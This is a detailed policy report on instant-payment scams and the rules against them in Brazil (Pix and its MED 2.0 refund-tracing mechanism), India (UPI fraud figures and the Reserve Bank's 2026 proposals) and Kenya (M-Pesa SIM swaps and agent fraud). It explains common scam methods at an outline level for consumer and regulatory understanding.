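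Most of the 70% rise in losses in 2024 came from people using Pix more. The value of all Pix payments rose 54% that year, from R$17.1 trillion to R$26.4 trillion. Fraud also got somewhat worse, as losses per R$1 million sent rose from about R$170 to about R$185.

### The key directory and its fraud flags

When someone types a recipient's Pix key, such as a phone number, the payment app looks it up in DICT, a directory that links each key to a person and an account. The app then shows the recipient's name so the payer can check it before confirming. DICT held more than 920 million keys at the end of 2025.

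Criminals got around this by changing the name attached to a key, for example to that of a well-known shop. Since July 2025, institutions have had to make sure that the names match the federal tax authority's records. They must also delete the keys of people and firms whose tax registration is irregular. These rules don't stop scammers from using a mule account in the mule's real name. Seeing the name only helps a payer who expected a different one, and if a scammer posing as a bank employee has told a worried customer to expect an unfamiliar name, the customer will probably pay anyway.

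DICT also holds fraud flags. When a bank confirms that a customer took part in a fraud, it flags the person, and every other institution in Pix can see the flag and feed it into its own checks. Since November 2023 the flag has also recorded the type of fraud. The central bank has gradually attached consequences to it:

- Since November 2024, an institution that confirms a fraud must reject all Pix payments to and from the customer involved, apart from returns of money.
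- Since September 2025, it must refuse to register new keys for that customer or let the customer move keys to it from elsewhere.
- Since October 2025, DICT has withheld the details of a key if the institution that holds the recipient's account has flagged the key or its owner. The payer's app then cannot start the payment.

All three apply only at the institution that raised the flag. A mule with accounts at five banks is certain to lose only one, and the other four banks decide for themselves what to do. This is presumably a deliberate compromise, because wrongly shutting someone out of every bank in Brazil would do serious harm in a country where 148 million people use Pix in a month. But it leaves gangs with accounts they can keep using.

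### Delays and limits

Flags only help against people whom a bank has already caught, so for everyone else the central bank relies on delaying payments or limiting their size.

The precautionary block lets the receiving bank hold an incoming payment for up to 72 hours if it suspects fraud. Within that time, the bank must either return the money to the payer or release it to its customer. The bank can block a payment before the victim complains or even notices the fraud. The block began in November 2021 and at first covered only individuals' accounts, so a gang could avoid it by receiving money in a company's account. It has covered company accounts since September 2025.

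In October 2021, the central bank introduced a standard cap of R$1,000 ($180) on transfers between individuals from 8 pm to 6 am, and told banks to wait at least 24 hours before raising a limit at a customer's request. Without the delay, a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit immediately. Banks must now base their limits on each customer's risk profile and behaviour, and customers can set their own limit to zero. A bank can also cut the limit to zero when the phone's location service is off.

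Since November 2024, a person using a phone or computer they have not registered with their bank can send at most R$200 ($36) in one payment and R$1,000 in a day, and can't register or change Pix keys from it. The R$200 limit is well chosen because it lets someone with a new phone make most payments. In 2025, 79% of payments between individuals and 92% of payments from individuals to businesses were below that amount. A thief with a stolen password can still take little.

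The device limit, however, does not stop scams that go through the victim's own phone, as many of those listed above do. The cousin and the bank customer pay from their registered phones, and the phantom hand operates the victim's phone. Night limits cover more cases because they apply no matter who is holding the phone, but a fake bank employee can avoid them by calling during the day.

### How the original MED worked

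MED started in November 2021. It covers scams, robbery and account takeover, so a Brazilian victim doesn't have to show whether the case counts as authorised or unauthorised fraud. It does not cover money sent to the wrong key by mistake.

Victims have 80 days from the payment to complain, as Araujo (2026), in *Golpe do Pix*, explains in a guide to making a claim, but money rarely waits that long. The original procedure had five steps:

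1. The victim complained to his or her bank, which sent an "infraction notice" to the receiving bank.
2. The receiving bank froze what was left in the account and had up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent.
3. If it agreed, the victim's bank had 72 hours to request a return.
4. The receiving bank sent back as much as the account held, up to the amount of the payment.
5. The receiving bank's customer got a fraud flag in DICT.

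Gangs got around this by splitting the money among mule accounts within minutes, leaving the receiving bank only a few reais to freeze. The bank could then report an empty account and close the case without losing any money. In Britain, by contrast, a bank that holds a mule's account now pays half of the victim's refund.

The 9.3% is a share of all disputed value, including claims the receiving bank rejected, so the share of confirmed fraud recovered must have been higher. It also leaves out victims who never complained and so got nothing back. Recovery in Britain is also low, at 16% by a slightly different measure, but victims there usually get a refund anyway.

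Victims used to lose more time because they had to reach their bank's call centre. Since October 2025, every institution in Pix has had to put a dispute button in its app. By March 2026 the central bank was already reviewing the button. Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026), the slides from a meeting of the Pix industry forum (Fórum Pix), lists the review's aims as clearer questions, better information and less misuse.

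### What MED 2.0 does differently

MED 2.0 replaces the single notice with a search. When a victim complains, the victim's bank opens a "recovery of funds" in DICT, starting from the victim's payment. DICT then looks for later payments out of the receiving account, then for payments out of the accounts that received those, and so on.

An algorithm picks the payments most likely to have carried the stolen money. The victim's bank can set how many steps the search covers, the smallest payment to follow, the number of payments to include, and how much time may pass between money entering an account and leaving it. The bank can also run the search in stages and use its own algorithm to choose the payments. A wider search should find more stolen money, but it also leads to notices about more innocent payments.

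DICT sends a notice to every receiving bank on the chosen paths. Each bank freezes the requested amount and takes up to seven days to decide whether its customer was involved in the fraud. Once all the banks have answered, the victim's bank can start the returns. DICT requests money from the first receiving account, then requests whatever is still missing from the others one at a time, stopping when the victim has everything back. Banco Central do Brasil told banks' technical staff that any frozen money left over can then go back to the account holders.

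A bank has to return money only if an unbroken chain of confirmed frauds connects its customer to the victim. Suppose the money went from the first account to Carla and then to Diego. If Carla's bank decides that she did nothing wrong, Diego keeps the money even if his bank is sure he is a mule, though he still gets a fraud flag. This rule protects people who received money from an honest person, but one careless bank in the middle of a chain can block returns from every account after it.

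The search also needed data on transfers between accounts at the same bank. The central bank didn't have this data, and a gang could have used such transfers to hide the trail. Since November 2025, banks have had to report them.

### R$10,000 through three mule accounts

Ana sends R$10,000 ($1,800) to someone she believes works for her bank. The money arrives in an account that a gang controls, and within five minutes the gang has divided it between three mules at three other banks:

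- Bruno receives R$4,000, spends R$3,000 of it on a phone from an honest shop and keeps R$1,000 in the account.
- Carla receives R$3,500, withdraws R$2,000 in cash and keeps R$1,500 in the account.
- Diego receives R$2,500 and hasn't touched it yet.

Half an hour later Ana realises what has happened and presses the dispute button.

| Where Ana's money is now | Amount | Original MED returns | MED 2.0 returns |
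|---|---|---|---|
| The gang's first account | R$0 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Bruno's account | R$1,000 | R$0 | R$1,000 |
| Carla's account | R$1,500 | R$0 | R$1,500 |
| Diego's account | R$2,500 | R$0 | R$2,500 |
| The honest shop | R$3,000 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Cash | R$2,000 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Total | R$10,000 | R$0 | R$5,000 |

Under the original MED, Ana's bank would have sent one notice, to the bank that held the gang's empty account. Under MED 2.0, she gets half her money back, and both the holder of the first account and the three mules get fraud flags.

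This assumes that DICT finds all three mules and that their banks freeze the accounts before the money moves again. If Ana had waited until the next morning, Diego would probably have emptied his account and Carla would have gone back to the cash machine. If the gang had moved everything into cryptocurrency in the first half hour, neither version would have returned anything. In the central bank's more optimistic example, a victim loses R$1,000 and gets it all back because one mule still has R$800 in an account.

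The shop did nothing wrong and keeps its R$3,000, but if the algorithm picks Bruno's purchase, the shop's bank has to freeze the money and investigate. The original MED would not have affected the shop, because it did not go beyond the first account. Whether honest sellers put up with the occasional freeze will depend on how often the algorithm picks them and how quickly their banks accept a receipt as proof.

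### Has MED 2.0 worked?

Banks could use MED 2.0 from 26 November 2025 and had to use it from 2 February 2026. Until May, its search covered only the victim's own payment, so it could not recover money from any account that the original MED would have missed. Tracing beyond that payment went live on 11 May 2026, so recovery figures for early 2026 are almost useless for judging it. There was still some confusion in August, when the central bank clarified that layered tracing was already running (Jornal de Brasília, *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, 2026).

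The Pix forum met again on 26 November 2026, and the central bank presented MED 2.0 as one of the main projects it had delivered that year. *Pix terá novas regras de segurança e melhorias em 2027* (2026), a report on the meeting by the state news agency Agência Brasil, published in Jornal de Uberaba, gives no recovery rate. By then the deadline had passed for victims to dispute payments made between May and early September, so the central bank should have had the data for a first estimate. In March it was working on indicators of MED 2.0's effectiveness.

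When a recovery figure does appear, it will not be cleanly comparable with the 9.3%, because the dispute button arrived between the two measurements. The button probably helps victims complain sooner, which would raise recovery even without better tracing. It also makes complaining easier for people with weak or false claims, which would lower the share of disputed money that comes back. A better test would compare how much banks recovered from the first account with how much they recovered from later ones, since only the money from later accounts is due to tracing.

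Tracing will very likely recover more money, since the original MED stopped at the point where gangs began to hide it. But gangs can respond by cashing out faster. Receiving banks also still judge fraud claims against their own customers, and at the March meeting the central bank was only starting to discuss minimum criteria for what counts as suspected fraud. Companies that start Pix payments on a customer's behalf from outside the bank's app will not join MED until 2027 at the earliest.

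The central bank's plans for 2027 focus more on stopping payments than on returning them. It intends to use machine learning to calculate each transaction's probability of fraud in real time and share it with the institutions involved, which could then reject the payment. The plans also include criteria for rejecting payments and for precautionary blocks, and a simpler way to recover money sent by mistake.

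### When the complaint is the scam

Criminals can exploit MED because it takes money out of accounts on the strength of a complaint. In one trick, a stranger sends a shop R$500, says it was a mistake and asks the shop to return the money to a different Pix key. Once the shop has done so, the stranger reports the original payment as fraud. If the shop's bank believes the complaint, MED takes another R$500 from the shop, leaving it with a loss of R$500.

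The safe response is to use the return function in the banking app, which sends the money back to the account it came from and links the two payments. Many honest people don't know this, and a shop that handles hundreds of payments a day may not notice the second withdrawal for weeks. Until recently, the shop had 30 days to challenge a fraudulent return, a process bank staff call "the MED of the MED". The central bank has extended the deadline to 80 days to protect merchants, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026) reported in September.

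The extension gives an honest merchant as long to object as a victim has to complain, which seems fair, but posing as a victim is no harder than before. By the time a shop wins its challenge, the false victim may have emptied the account that received the returned money.

### Attacks on the firms connected to Pix

Since July 2025 criminals have also stolen directly from institutions that take part in Pix. In the first big case, thieves used an employee's login at C&M Software, which connects smaller institutions to Pix, and took at least R$541 million (about $100 million) from one of its clients. In late August attackers tried to move about R$710 million through Sinqia, another technology supplier. In September the central bank capped payments at R$15,000 ($2,700) each for institutions that it has not authorised or that connect through such suppliers. Stealing R$541 million would now take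 more than 36,000 payments, which should make the theft easier to notice. The central bank also brought forward the deadline for unauthorised payment institutions to apply for a licence, from December to May 2026, and raised the wait before an expelled institution can reapply from one year to five. A minimum capital of R$5 million ($900,000), announced before the attacks, took effect in January 2026. The thieves took the money from accounts that institutions use to settle payments and deceived no payer, so these thefts were not scams on customers. Warnings, name checks and device limits would not have stopped them, and counting them as Pix scams would make ordinary users look far more exposed than they are. The thieves still needed accounts to receive the money, so they relied on some of the same mules and cash-out routes as the people who hijack WhatsApp accounts.

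## India's UPI: payment requests, conflicting loss figures and a proposed delay

Brazil's main reform tries to recover money after a scam. The debate in India has been more about stopping victims from sending it, partly because the best-known UPI scam tricked people into making a payment when they thought they were receiving one.

### A payment that looks like a receipt

A UPI user links a bank account to an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay and gets a UPI ID, which looks like an email address. Others can pay the user through that ID, a phone number or a QR code, without needing the account number. The payer approves each payment with a PIN. Receiving money requires no PIN, so the only everyday reasons to enter one are to send money or check a balance.

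Until October 2025, a UPI user could ask another account holder for money by sending a collect request, which Business Today's *NPCI to tighten UPI rules* (2025) also calls a "pull transaction". The other person saw the request in their app and could approve it with their PIN. Friends used these requests to settle a restaurant bill or remind each other of a debt.

Suppose Kavita advertises a used fridge for ₹8,000 ($89). A buyer phones, agrees to the price without haggling and says he is sending the money now. A request for ₹8,000 appears in her app, perhaps with a note that reads "payment for fridge". The buyer tells her to accept it and enter her PIN. She does, and ₹8,000 leaves her account. If she calls back to complain, he may apologise for the mix-up and send a second request, calling it a refund.

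This is APP fraud, since Kavita approved the payment herself. It takes much less persuasion than a fake bank call. The buyer only needs her to assume that she must enter her PIN to receive money, as she would at a cash machine. He doesn't have to frighten her or spend weeks winning her trust.

Two variants exploit the same misunderstanding. In one, a scammer posing as a buyer sends the seller a QR code and says to scan it to get paid, although scanning a UPI code starts a payment from the person who scans it. In the other, someone whose payment has failed searches for a helpline and finds a number that a scammer has planted online. The fake customer care agent offers a refund, then asks the caller to approve a request, scan a code or install a remote access app. The remote access version resembles Brazil's phantom hand scam.

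### What happened when collect requests ended

NPCI, which runs UPI, restricted collect requests in two stages, first limiting them to ₹2,000 ($22) each. Eastern Mirror's *NPCI bans P2P collect requests in UPI from October 1* (2025) reported that collect-request fraud had been common in UPI's early days and fell dramatically after the cap, though it gave no figures. It also reported a limit of 50 successful transactions a day, so one account could collect at most ₹1 lakh ($1,100) daily. The cap gave scammers good reason to switch methods, since a ten-minute phone call might bring in only ₹2,000.

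NPCI then abolished collect requests between individuals. In a circular dated 29 July 2025, quoted in The Week's *NPCI to stop UPI P2P 'collect requests' from Oct 1* (2025), it told banks and apps not to start, route or process them after 1 October. Online shops could still send a customer a request at checkout.

The ban is very reliable because the network refuses the request, however convincing the caller is and however many people he rings. Honest users who lost the feature can ask for money by text message instead. But the ban covers only one version of the scam. A victim who scans a QR code starts the payment in their own app, and neither the ban nor the old ₹2,000 cap applies to those payments.

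There seems to be no public count of UPI fraud by type of scam before and after the ban, so there is little evidence on what replaced collect requests. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, gives totals for all UPI fraud up to November 2025. These totals cover only two months after the ban, but they show how UPI fraud was changing before it.

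Reported UPI fraud fell from 13.42 lakh cases in the financial year 2023–24 (April to March) to 12.64 lakh in 2024–25, while UPI payments grew from about 131 billion to 186 billion. The rate therefore fell from about 10 cases per million payments to 7. In the eight months from April to November 2025 there were 10.64 lakh cases, a monthly average 26% higher than in 2024–25. Payments grew by about as much, so the rate stayed near 7 per million.

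The big improvement therefore came before the ban. It may be partly due to NPCI's fraud monitoring, which helps banks decline suspicious payments, or to users learning how the PIN works. Any effect of the ban itself would appear in figures for 2026 and would probably be small, since the cap had already made the scam unprofitable.

### Three counts of Indian fraud

Indian newspapers and politicians quote fraud totals that differ by a factor of several hundred. The table compares the ministry's UPI figures, the national cybercrime portal's complaint figures cited by the Reserve Bank of India, and the frauds that banks reported to the Reserve Bank. The bank-reported figures come from an August 2026 parliamentary answer, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

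| Year | UPI fraud (financial year) | Portal complaints (calendar year) | Banks' fraud reports (financial year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or 2021–22 | 4.07 lakh cases, ₹242 crore | 2.6 lakh cases, ₹551 crore | 65,890 cases, ₹252 crore |
| 2022 or 2022–23 | 7.25 lakh cases, ₹573 crore | 6.9 lakh cases, ₹2,290 crore | 75,770 cases, ₹420 crore |
| 2023 or 2023–24 | 13.42 lakh cases, ₹1,087 crore | 13.1 lakh cases, ₹7,465 crore | 293,239 cases, ₹2,061 crore |
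| 2024 or 2024–25 | 12.64 lakh cases, ₹981 crore | 24 lakh cases, ₹22,848 crore | 144,855 cases, ₹822 crore |
| 2025 or 2025–26 | 10.64 lakh cases, ₹805 crore (to November) | 28 lakh cases, ₹22,931 crore | 5,997 cases, ₹36 crore |

The last column shows India's digital payment fraud falling steeply over two years because the Reserve Bank changed what banks report. Since it revised its fraud rules in July 2024, banks have included only payment frauds that they conclude were against the bank itself. When Kavita sends ₹8,000 to a false buyer, she loses the money and the bank doesn't, so her case no longer counts. Banks reported 355 UPI cases in 2025–26, worth ₹1.73 crore ($190,000). More than half of the 5,997 cases involved payments linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number.

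The Reserve Bank's annual report gives an even smaller total for 2025–26, of 293 digital payment cases worth ₹29 crore ($3.2 million). It counts only frauds of ₹1 lakh or more, which appears to explain the difference. Subtracting the 293 cases from the 5,997 leaves about 5,700 worth ₹7 crore, or ₹12,000 ($130) each, while the 293 average almost ₹10 lakh ($11,000). Both totals are correct, but they don't measure how much Indians lose to scams, and quoting either as "digital payment fraud in India" would understate the losses by a factor of more than 600.

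The ministry's UPI column probably comes from a registry to which banks and payment firms have had to report payment fraud since 2020. It counts each UPI fraud that a customer reported and the bank accepted, whoever lost the money. In the first three years it contains more cases than the portal, even though the portal covers every kind of digital payment. Many UPI victims must have told their bank but not the portal, so the UPI figures are not a subset of the portal's.

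Reported losses rose 41-fold in three years, which is too steep to reflect more fraud alone. Some of the portal's growth since 2021 must come from more people hearing about it and about the 1930 helpline, which feeds into the same system. In 2025 reported losses barely changed, though complaints rose by 17%, which is a more believable sign that large losses have levelled off.

Both sets of figures are consistent with many small scams and few large ones taking place on UPI. The average UPI case in 2024–25 was about ₹7,800 ($86), while the average portal complaint in 2025 was about ₹82,000 ($910). UPI generally limits payments between people to ₹1 lakh a day, so a scammer after someone's life savings will usually ask for a different kind of bank transfer. The portal's ₹22,931 crore is the best available figure for the country's total losses, and the ministry's ₹981 crore is the best for UPI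 losses. Adding them would count many victims twice.

The UPI figure works out to about ₹38 lost per ₹1 million (₹10 lakh) sent in 2024–25, compared with £116 per £1 million on Faster Payments in the first year of Britain's refund rule. UPI may be safer, but refunds encourage British victims to report losses, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### The Reserve Bank's four proposals

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India asked for views on four measures against APP fraud. It reasoned that victims could move their savings in seconds and rarely got them back. Three of the measures would slow some payments down or add a check to them, and the fourth would let customers restrict their own accounts.

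The proposal that got the most attention was a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 ($110) or more. The sender's bank would provisionally debit the account and hold the money, and the sender could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the customer to confirm it. The delay would apply to transfers by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, but not to merchant payments, recurring payments or cheques. Customers could also exempt a particular payee or an urgent payment.

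The Reserve Bank based the threshold on the portal's data, in which transactions above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of cases but 98.5% of the money. An hour's delay would give the victim time away from the scammer's pressure and let the bank act before the money moved on.

The Reserve Bank itself listed several objections to the delay. Banks would have to build systems for queuing and cancelling payments, users would wonder why some transfers were instant and others weren't, and a delay goes against the main purpose of an instant payment system. Its most serious objection was that a scammer can tell the victim to use the exemption. Someone who believes they are talking to the police will probably approve an "urgent payment" as readily as they approved the transfer.

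Scammers could also avoid the delay by splitting payments. Because the threshold applies to each transaction, a scammer could ask for eleven payments of ₹9,100 instead of one of ₹1 lakh, unless banks added up payments to the same person. The delay would do nothing for the typical UPI victim, who loses less than ₹10,000. An hour's wait would help most with scams that depend on haste and least with those, such as investment scams, in which the victim has trusted the scammer for weeks.

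Delaying only suspicious payments would inconvenience far fewer people, and the Reserve Bank asked whether banks should decide case by case. Banks would need to be able to tell which payments are suspicious. The Reserve Bank is developing a platform that would give the sending bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment, which could make a selective delay workable.

The second proposal would require a trusted person, such as an adult child, to approve transfers above ₹50,000 ($560) by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities. Anyone else could opt in. Customers would have to wait 24 hours to leave the scheme or change their trusted person, so that a scammer couldn't talk them through it in a single call. The exemptions would be the same as for the delay. Amounts above this threshold made up nearly 92% of the money reported to the portal, though that share covers victims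 of all ages.

Approval from a second person is a better safeguard than a second password because the scammer has not been manipulating that person. But the trusted person would have power over an account they don't own, which Indian banking practice does not recognise, and an urgent hospital payment could be delayed if they are asleep or on a plane. Some relatives also financially abuse older people, and the scheme would give an abusive relative a veto over the victim's payments. Requiring the scheme for every disabled person is hard to defend, and the Reserve Bank itself asked whether the rule should cover only some disabled people.

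The third proposal targeted mule accounts and was the only one to restrict the receiving account. An account could receive at most ₹25 lakh ($28,000) a year unless the bank had confirmed that the customer had a genuine need for more. Any excess would appear in the account but stay frozen until the customer explained it, and would return to the sender after 30 days if they didn't. The cap would apply to individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, but not to companies or government bodies.

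This would raise the number of mules a gang needs. If all ₹22,931 crore reported in 2025 had gone into accounts under the ceiling, gangs would have had to fill about 92,000 of them to receive it, before passing any of it on. That would hinder criminals but perhaps not stop them in a country of India's size, and a small gang could stay under the limit anyway. The burden on honest people would also be considerable. Someone who sells a flat or a small trader who has a good year would have to produce documents to get at their own money. MuleHunter.AI, a tool from the Reserve Bank's innovation arm, instead looks for accounts that behave like mule accounts.

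The last proposal would let account holders switch any payment channel on or off, set their own limits and use a single "kill switch" to stop all digital payments. Turning payments back on would require stricter checks or a visit to a branch. The Reserve Bank also asked whether new accounts should start with digital payments switched off, which would hinder mules slightly.

A kill switch mainly helps against unauthorised fraud, which is now negligible according to the same paper, and only if the customer notices in time. During an APP scam, the victim doesn't want to stop the payment. Limits are more useful because people set them in advance, when nobody is rushing them.

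### What survived into the November draft

Comments on the four proposals closed on 8 May 2026. On 23 November the Reserve Bank published draft rules that differ a lot from its April proposals. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported that the draft no longer included the mandatory one-hour delay.

| April proposal | November draft |
|---|---|
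| One-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 or more | Dropped |
| Trusted person, compulsory for people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, above ₹50,000 | Voluntary for all customers, above an amount they choose; excludes UPI |
| Ceiling of ₹25 lakh a year on money into unreviewed accounts | Apparently absent |
| Customer limits and an off switch | Kept, with the "stop switch" as its new name |

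Under the draft, the bank would cancel a transfer if the trusted person did not approve it within one hour. Customers could cap each payment, the total to one recipient or the total per day, and could close a channel during certain hours. Mithun MK's *RBI draft*, in the newspaper The Pioneer, reports that these limits would override any higher limit that the bank or payment system allows.

The stop switch would block all new payments that the customer starts, new payment mandates, and attempts to register the account on another UPI app. The block on registration is aimed at a thief who has the victim's details and is setting up a second phone. Loan instalments and existing mandates would continue, and the account could still receive money. Turning the switch off would require authentication at least as strong as that used to turn it on.

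The Reserve Bank has kept the measures that inconvenience ordinary users least and dropped the ones most likely to interrupt APP fraud. Its list of objections suggests it did so because a one-hour wait would have changed how India pays for things. But a voluntary scheme reaches people who already worry about scams, or whose children do, and most victims didn't expect to be scammed.

The trusted-person check excludes UPI, but the largest losses mostly go through other payment methods, which limits the harm from this gap. Still, a scammer who learns that transfers above ₹50,000 need a daughter's approval can ask the victim to pay by UPI in daily instalments instead. Customers could close the gap by also setting a low UPI limit, though some may not think to do so.

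The public can comment until 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would not start until 1 July 2027, so the details could still change and the delay could in theory come back.

### Compensation, and how it differs from Britain's rule

India's existing rules on customer liability date from 2017 and cover only unauthorised transactions. If neither the customer nor the bank was at fault, customers who report within three working days lose nothing, and those who take four to seven days bear a limited loss. Customers who shared a code with a caller generally bear all losses until they report the fraud, because the bank can treat sharing the code as negligence.

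The Reserve Bank of India finalised new rules on 24 June 2026. According to its *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026), it issued separate directions for seven types of bank, all in force from 1 January 2027. The terms below come from its *Third Amendment Directions* (2026) for local area banks. The law firm Fox Mandal summarises the same terms for commercial banks in *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026).

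If the bank was negligent, the customer gets everything back, whether or not they reported the fraud. They also get everything back if a third party, such as a payment app or phone company, was at fault and they report the fraud within five days. The bank must prove that the customer was liable. The main change is compensation for customers who were themselves negligent, for example by giving a caller their code or installing a malicious app.

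| | Britain | India, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss covered | Any, with refunds up to £85,000 | Up to ₹50,000 ($560) |
| Refund | Full loss, less an excess of up to £100 | 85% of the loss after recoveries, up to ₹25,000 ($280) |
| Time to report | 13 months from the last payment | Five days |
| Number of claims | No lifetime limit | One per lifetime |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Reserve Bank 76%, the two banks 12% each |
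| Careless customers | Refunded unless grossly negligent | Eligible, if the loss is genuine |
| Duration | No end date | Frauds in the first year only |

Suppose a caller tricks a man into reading out a code and takes ₹40,000 ($440) from his account. If none of it is recovered, he gets ₹25,000 in compensation, of which the Reserve Bank pays ₹19,118 and the two banks pay ₹2,941 each. If his bank recovers ₹15,000, his net loss is ₹25,000 and he gets 85% of that, ₹21,250, which leaves him ₹3,750 short. If he had lost ₹50,001, he would have got nothing from the scheme.

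That cliff is odd, but the scheme is meant for small losses. Varun Matlani, a lawyer writing on TaxGuru (2026), cites the Reserve Bank's governor as saying that nearly 65% of digital frauds are below ₹50,000. Judging by the portal's figures, those cases account for only about 8% of the money. Compensating all of them at 2025 levels would cost at most about ₹1,600 crore ($180 million) a year, and in practice much less, since many victims will miss the five-day deadline or never hear of the scheme.

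The Indian scheme also gives banks much less reason to prevent fraud than the British one does. If a mule account took ₹50,000 from each of a hundred victims, or ₹50 lakh ($56,000) in all, the bank holding it would pay at most ₹2.94 lakh ($3,300), about 6% of the total. A British receiving bank would owe half of the refunds. Matlani expects the Reserve Bank to shift more of the cost to banks over time. He also notes that the limit of one claim per lifetime may be too strict for older people whom scammers target repeatedly, though it limits moral hazard, as does the 15% that victims must bear.

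A bigger uncertainty is whether the scheme covers people like Kavita. The final rules define a fraudulent transaction as an unauthorised one, one that a third party makes with credentials obtained by fraud, or one that the customer approves "under coercion or duress". Someone who reads out a code fits the second description. Kavita approved the payment herself because the buyer lied to her, but nobody threatened her, and the definition doesn't mention deception of this kind. Read literally, it would exclude payments to fake sellers and into fake investments, which make up much of APP fraud and are covered by the British rule.

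There is some reason to expect a looser reading, because the same rules count ignoring a bank's warning that a payment is "likely a scam" as customer negligence. That would be a strange thing to include if deceived payers could never claim. Matlani read the March draft as covering people tricked by scammers, such as a customer who pays a fake customs officer. Banks will have to decide how to read the rules from January, though the Reserve Bank could settle the question by adding one word.

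The full refund for bank negligence may matter more than the compensation, because it has no ₹50,000 limit. The November draft would widen the definition of negligence from 1 January 2027, six months before the stop switch arrives. According to Business Standard's editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), the additions include failing to respond promptly to complaints and failing to apply limits the customer has set. The Supreme Court has gone further and pressed for banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour, and to compensate victims when poor checks contributed to the loss. If that became a rule, an Indian bank that let a pensioner send her life savings to a stranger could owe her the full amount.

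## Kenya's M-Pesa: SIM swaps, agents and insiders

The rules in Britain, Brazil and India all work through banks. With M-Pesa, the phone company Safaricom does most of the jobs that those countries divide up. It opens the accounts, runs the ledger, pays the agents who handle cash, controls who gets a replacement SIM card and handles complaints when money goes missing. M-Pesa has 89.1% of Kenya's mobile money market, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya in focus as East Africa flagged over mobile cash fraud*, so most Kenyan victims depend on one company's procedures.

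### An account without a bank

M-Pesa began in 2007 as a menu on the SIM card (TechCabal, *The telecom that built a bank by accident*, 2025), so it worked on the cheapest phones. Customers can now also use an app, but the account is still a balance tied to a phone number and protected by a PIN.

Suppose Wanjiru wants to send KSh 2,000 ($15) to her mother. She hands the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who transfers KSh 2,000 from the shop's M-Pesa balance to hers. She then enters her mother's number, the amount and her PIN on her phone. Her mother gets a text message confirming the payment, walks to an agent near her home, shows her identity card and withdraws the money in cash, less a fee. Safaricom pays both agents a commission.

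Anyone who controls a customer's phone number and M-Pesa PIN can take the money in the account. M-Pesa sends receipts by text, so people are used to treating a text as proof of payment. A thief can cash out almost anywhere, since M-Pesa had 262,016 agents in March 2024, according to Safaricom's *2024 Sustainable Business Report* (2024). The main obstacles are that someone has to turn up in person and that a village shop has limited cash.

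### Money "sent by mistake"

A man gets what looks like an M-Pesa text confirming that a stranger has sent him KSh 3,000 ($23). A minute later she phones in tears, saying she typed the wrong number and the money was for a hospital bill. He sends her KSh 3,000, then finds that the text was fake and he has given away his own money.

The scam needs only a text and a phone call, so it works on any phone. Kenyan newspapers reported it within a few years of M-Pesa's launch, when few Kenyans had smartphones, and traced some of the messages to prisoners. The scammer's story is believable because people do type wrong numbers, though less often now that Safaricom shows the recipient's name before a payment.

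In a second version, the scammer sends real money, persuades the recipient to return it, and then gets it back again by asking Safaricom to reverse the original payment, as in the MED trick in Brazil. Some customers cheat shops in a similar way. They pay, leave with the goods and then claim the payment was a mistake. The safe response is to send nothing and tell the caller to ask Safaricom for a reversal, since the company can see whether the payment exists.

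### The caller who wants a PIN

In another old scam, a caller claims to be from Safaricom customer care, mentions a blocked account, a faulty registration or a prize, and asks for the M-Pesa PIN. This scam also works on any phone and needs no internet connection.

To use the PIN, the thief also needs control of the customer's phone number. So the caller either talks the customer through a payment on the customer's own phone, which is APP fraud, or keeps the PIN for a SIM swap.

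In-person tricks may be a bigger problem than phone calls, though. Safaricom named social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or approving payments) as the leading fraud threat to its customers in the year to March 2026. In-person tricks were the largest contributor, according to *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases* (Wakoba, 2026). Many M-Pesa customers do their business at a shop counter, where a stranger can watch them enter a PIN or offer to "fix" the phone. Cheaper calls and better-written messages would not help these scammers much.

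### How a SIM swap works

GSMA's *Fraud and Scams* (2025), a guide from the mobile operators' association, lists SIM swaps among the top fraud concerns in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In outline, a SIM swap against an M-Pesa customer has five steps:

1. The criminal collects the victim's personal details from a phone call, social media, a data leak or a corrupt insider.
2. The criminal poses as the victim and asks for a replacement SIM, or pays someone who can issue one.
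3. The victim's phone loses its signal, and calls and texts now reach the criminal.
4. The criminal gets into the M-Pesa account, and often into bank accounts and lending apps that send security codes to the same number.
5. An accomplice withdraws the money from an agent.

A SIM swap can work on a victim who has no smartphone, but it usually requires someone at the phone company or one of its dealers to make a mistake or take a bribe.

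Peter Mwanzo, the officer in charge of Kasarani police division in Nairobi, told a court how he lost KSh 597,100 ($4,600) this way in less than six hours, according to the Kenyan news site Business Today. Most of the money came from his Equity Bank account and passed through his M-Pesa account to a number he didn't know. Someone then withdrew it in Mulot, a small town in Bomet County.

SIM-swap thefts often happen on Friday and Saturday nights, according to Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack*. The victim's only warning may be a loss of signal, and a customer whose phone loses it at 11 pm on a Saturday may assume that the network is down and go to bed.

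### Agents as victims and offenders

Agents lose money to a version of the forged text. A customer asks to withdraw cash, the agent's phone shows what looks like a confirmation, and the agent hands over notes without checking the shop's balance. An agent with a queue is an easy target. Agents also get calls from people posing as Safaricom employees, and a shop's balance is usually larger than a customer's.

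Dishonest agents can overcharge customers or watch them enter their PINs. For years agents wrote each customer's name, phone number and identity number in a paper logbook, so a stolen or copied book gave scammers a list of people to call.

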